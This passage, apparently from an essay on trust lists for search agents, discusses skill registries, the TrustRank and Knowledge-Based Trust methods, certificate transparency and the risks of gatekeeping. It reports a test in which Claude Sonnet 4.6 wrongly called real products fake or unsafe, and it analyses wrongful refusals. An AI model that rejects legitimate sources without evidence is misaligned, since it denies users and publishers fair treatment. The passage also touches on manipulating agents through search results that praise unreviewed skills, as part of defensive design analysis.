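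Suppose the top three search results all praise a skill that nobody has reviewed. The registry has verified the skill's namespace, and its code passes a malware scan. The agent may mention the skill as unverified and offer to try it in a sandbox, but application code will block full access, however persuasive the three pages are. If the trust service is offline, the verdict is "unknown" and the outcome is the same. Approval applies to the hash of a specific version, so the publisher can't get a harmless version approved and then swap in another.

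An agent must distinguish "unknown" from "rejected". In the SearchGEO side test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called real products fake or unsafe. An agent that makes this distinction could decline to install an unreviewed skill while telling the user that it had found no evidence against the skill.

### Which designs have evidence behind them

The published tests of TrustRank and Knowledge-Based Trust measured how well they classified websites and did not involve search agents. Certificate Transparency has exposed misconduct by certificate issuers, which is strong evidence that separating indexing from trust decisions can work, though for a much narrower question than whether a web page is true.

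In the closest test with language models, Yao and colleagues found that choosing pages by a separate authority score improved the answers. The same model gave the scores and wrote the answers, so the test supports scoring authority in a separate step but doesn't show what a separate owner would add.

Registry ownership checks, C2PA signatures and domain allowlists are all in use, but their effect on the accuracy of agents' answers is largely unmeasured. Competing trust services built on a shared index are mostly a proposal. A direct test would compare an agent's answers on the same documents when trust is merged into the ranking, when it is in a separate field, and when application code enforces the trust decision. The test would need to count wrongful refusals as well as accepted false claims.

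### The gatekeeping dispute

Any list of trusted sources gives power to whoever keeps it and may entrench incumbents. TrustRank favored incumbents because every seed belonged to an established institution, and a good site that nobody linked to got no trust. Whether this happens depends on what the trust component measures. Knowledge-Based Trust gave high scores to 65 trustworthy sites with a PageRank of 0.5 or less because it checked their facts instead of their links. A list based on testing is likely to be fairer to newcomers than one based on reputation, though testing takes more resources.

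Slow review hurts new and marginal sources most. Suppose a store has 98 safe skills and two malicious ones, and reviewers have approved only 60 of the safe ones. A rule that requires review blocks 38 safe skills to stop the two malicious ones. This may be the right choice for skills that can spend money, because an unreviewed skill has only a 95 per cent chance of being safe, which is below the 99 per cent threshold. The same rule would be far too strict for skills that run in a sandbox. Wrongful refusals therefore result partly from using one standard for every action. A sandbox also lets new sources build a record.

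Claims can't be isolated in a sandbox the way untrusted software can. A patient group that notices a drug's side effect before any medical journal does may be right and still be missing from every list of trusted sources. An agent can report the group's claim with its source and describe it as unconfirmed. That is better than omitting it, but many users will probably discount it.

Capture is harder to prevent. A list's owner might sell places, favour business partners or give in to a government. Publishing the list, the reasons for each decision and a record of changes would make abuse easier to spot, much as public logs did for certificates, but it wouldn't force a dishonest owner to stop.

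The usual remedy is to have competing trust providers, so that no single owner decides for everyone. Browsers already work this way, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each running their own programme for trusting certificate issuers. But a website needs to work in every major browser, so one browser's refusal can be decisive for an issuer. Google's Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large issuer, in late 2024, and within months Entrust had sold its public certificate business. If most people use one of three or four assistants, a publisher that one of them distrusts could be in a similar position.

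Users could instead choose their own lists. Someone might follow a medical society on health and a consumer group on products, which suits Wilson's view of authority. But someone who believes that water harms digestion could choose a list of wellness blogs, and the agent would then confirm the belief while appearing careful. Simpson had the same concern about personalised search. Choice is easiest to defend when the user is the one harmed by a mistake. An employer has good reason to set the list for software on its own network. When an agent answers from a user's chosen list, it can at least name the list and mention when other lists disagree.

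Without an explicit trust list, a search company still decides which pages an agent sees, and the agent chooses among them based on famous names and repeated claims. Publishers can't inspect those decisions and have little chance of appealing them. A trust list can be just as biased, but critics can read it, compare it with a rival list and point to the entries they think are wrong.
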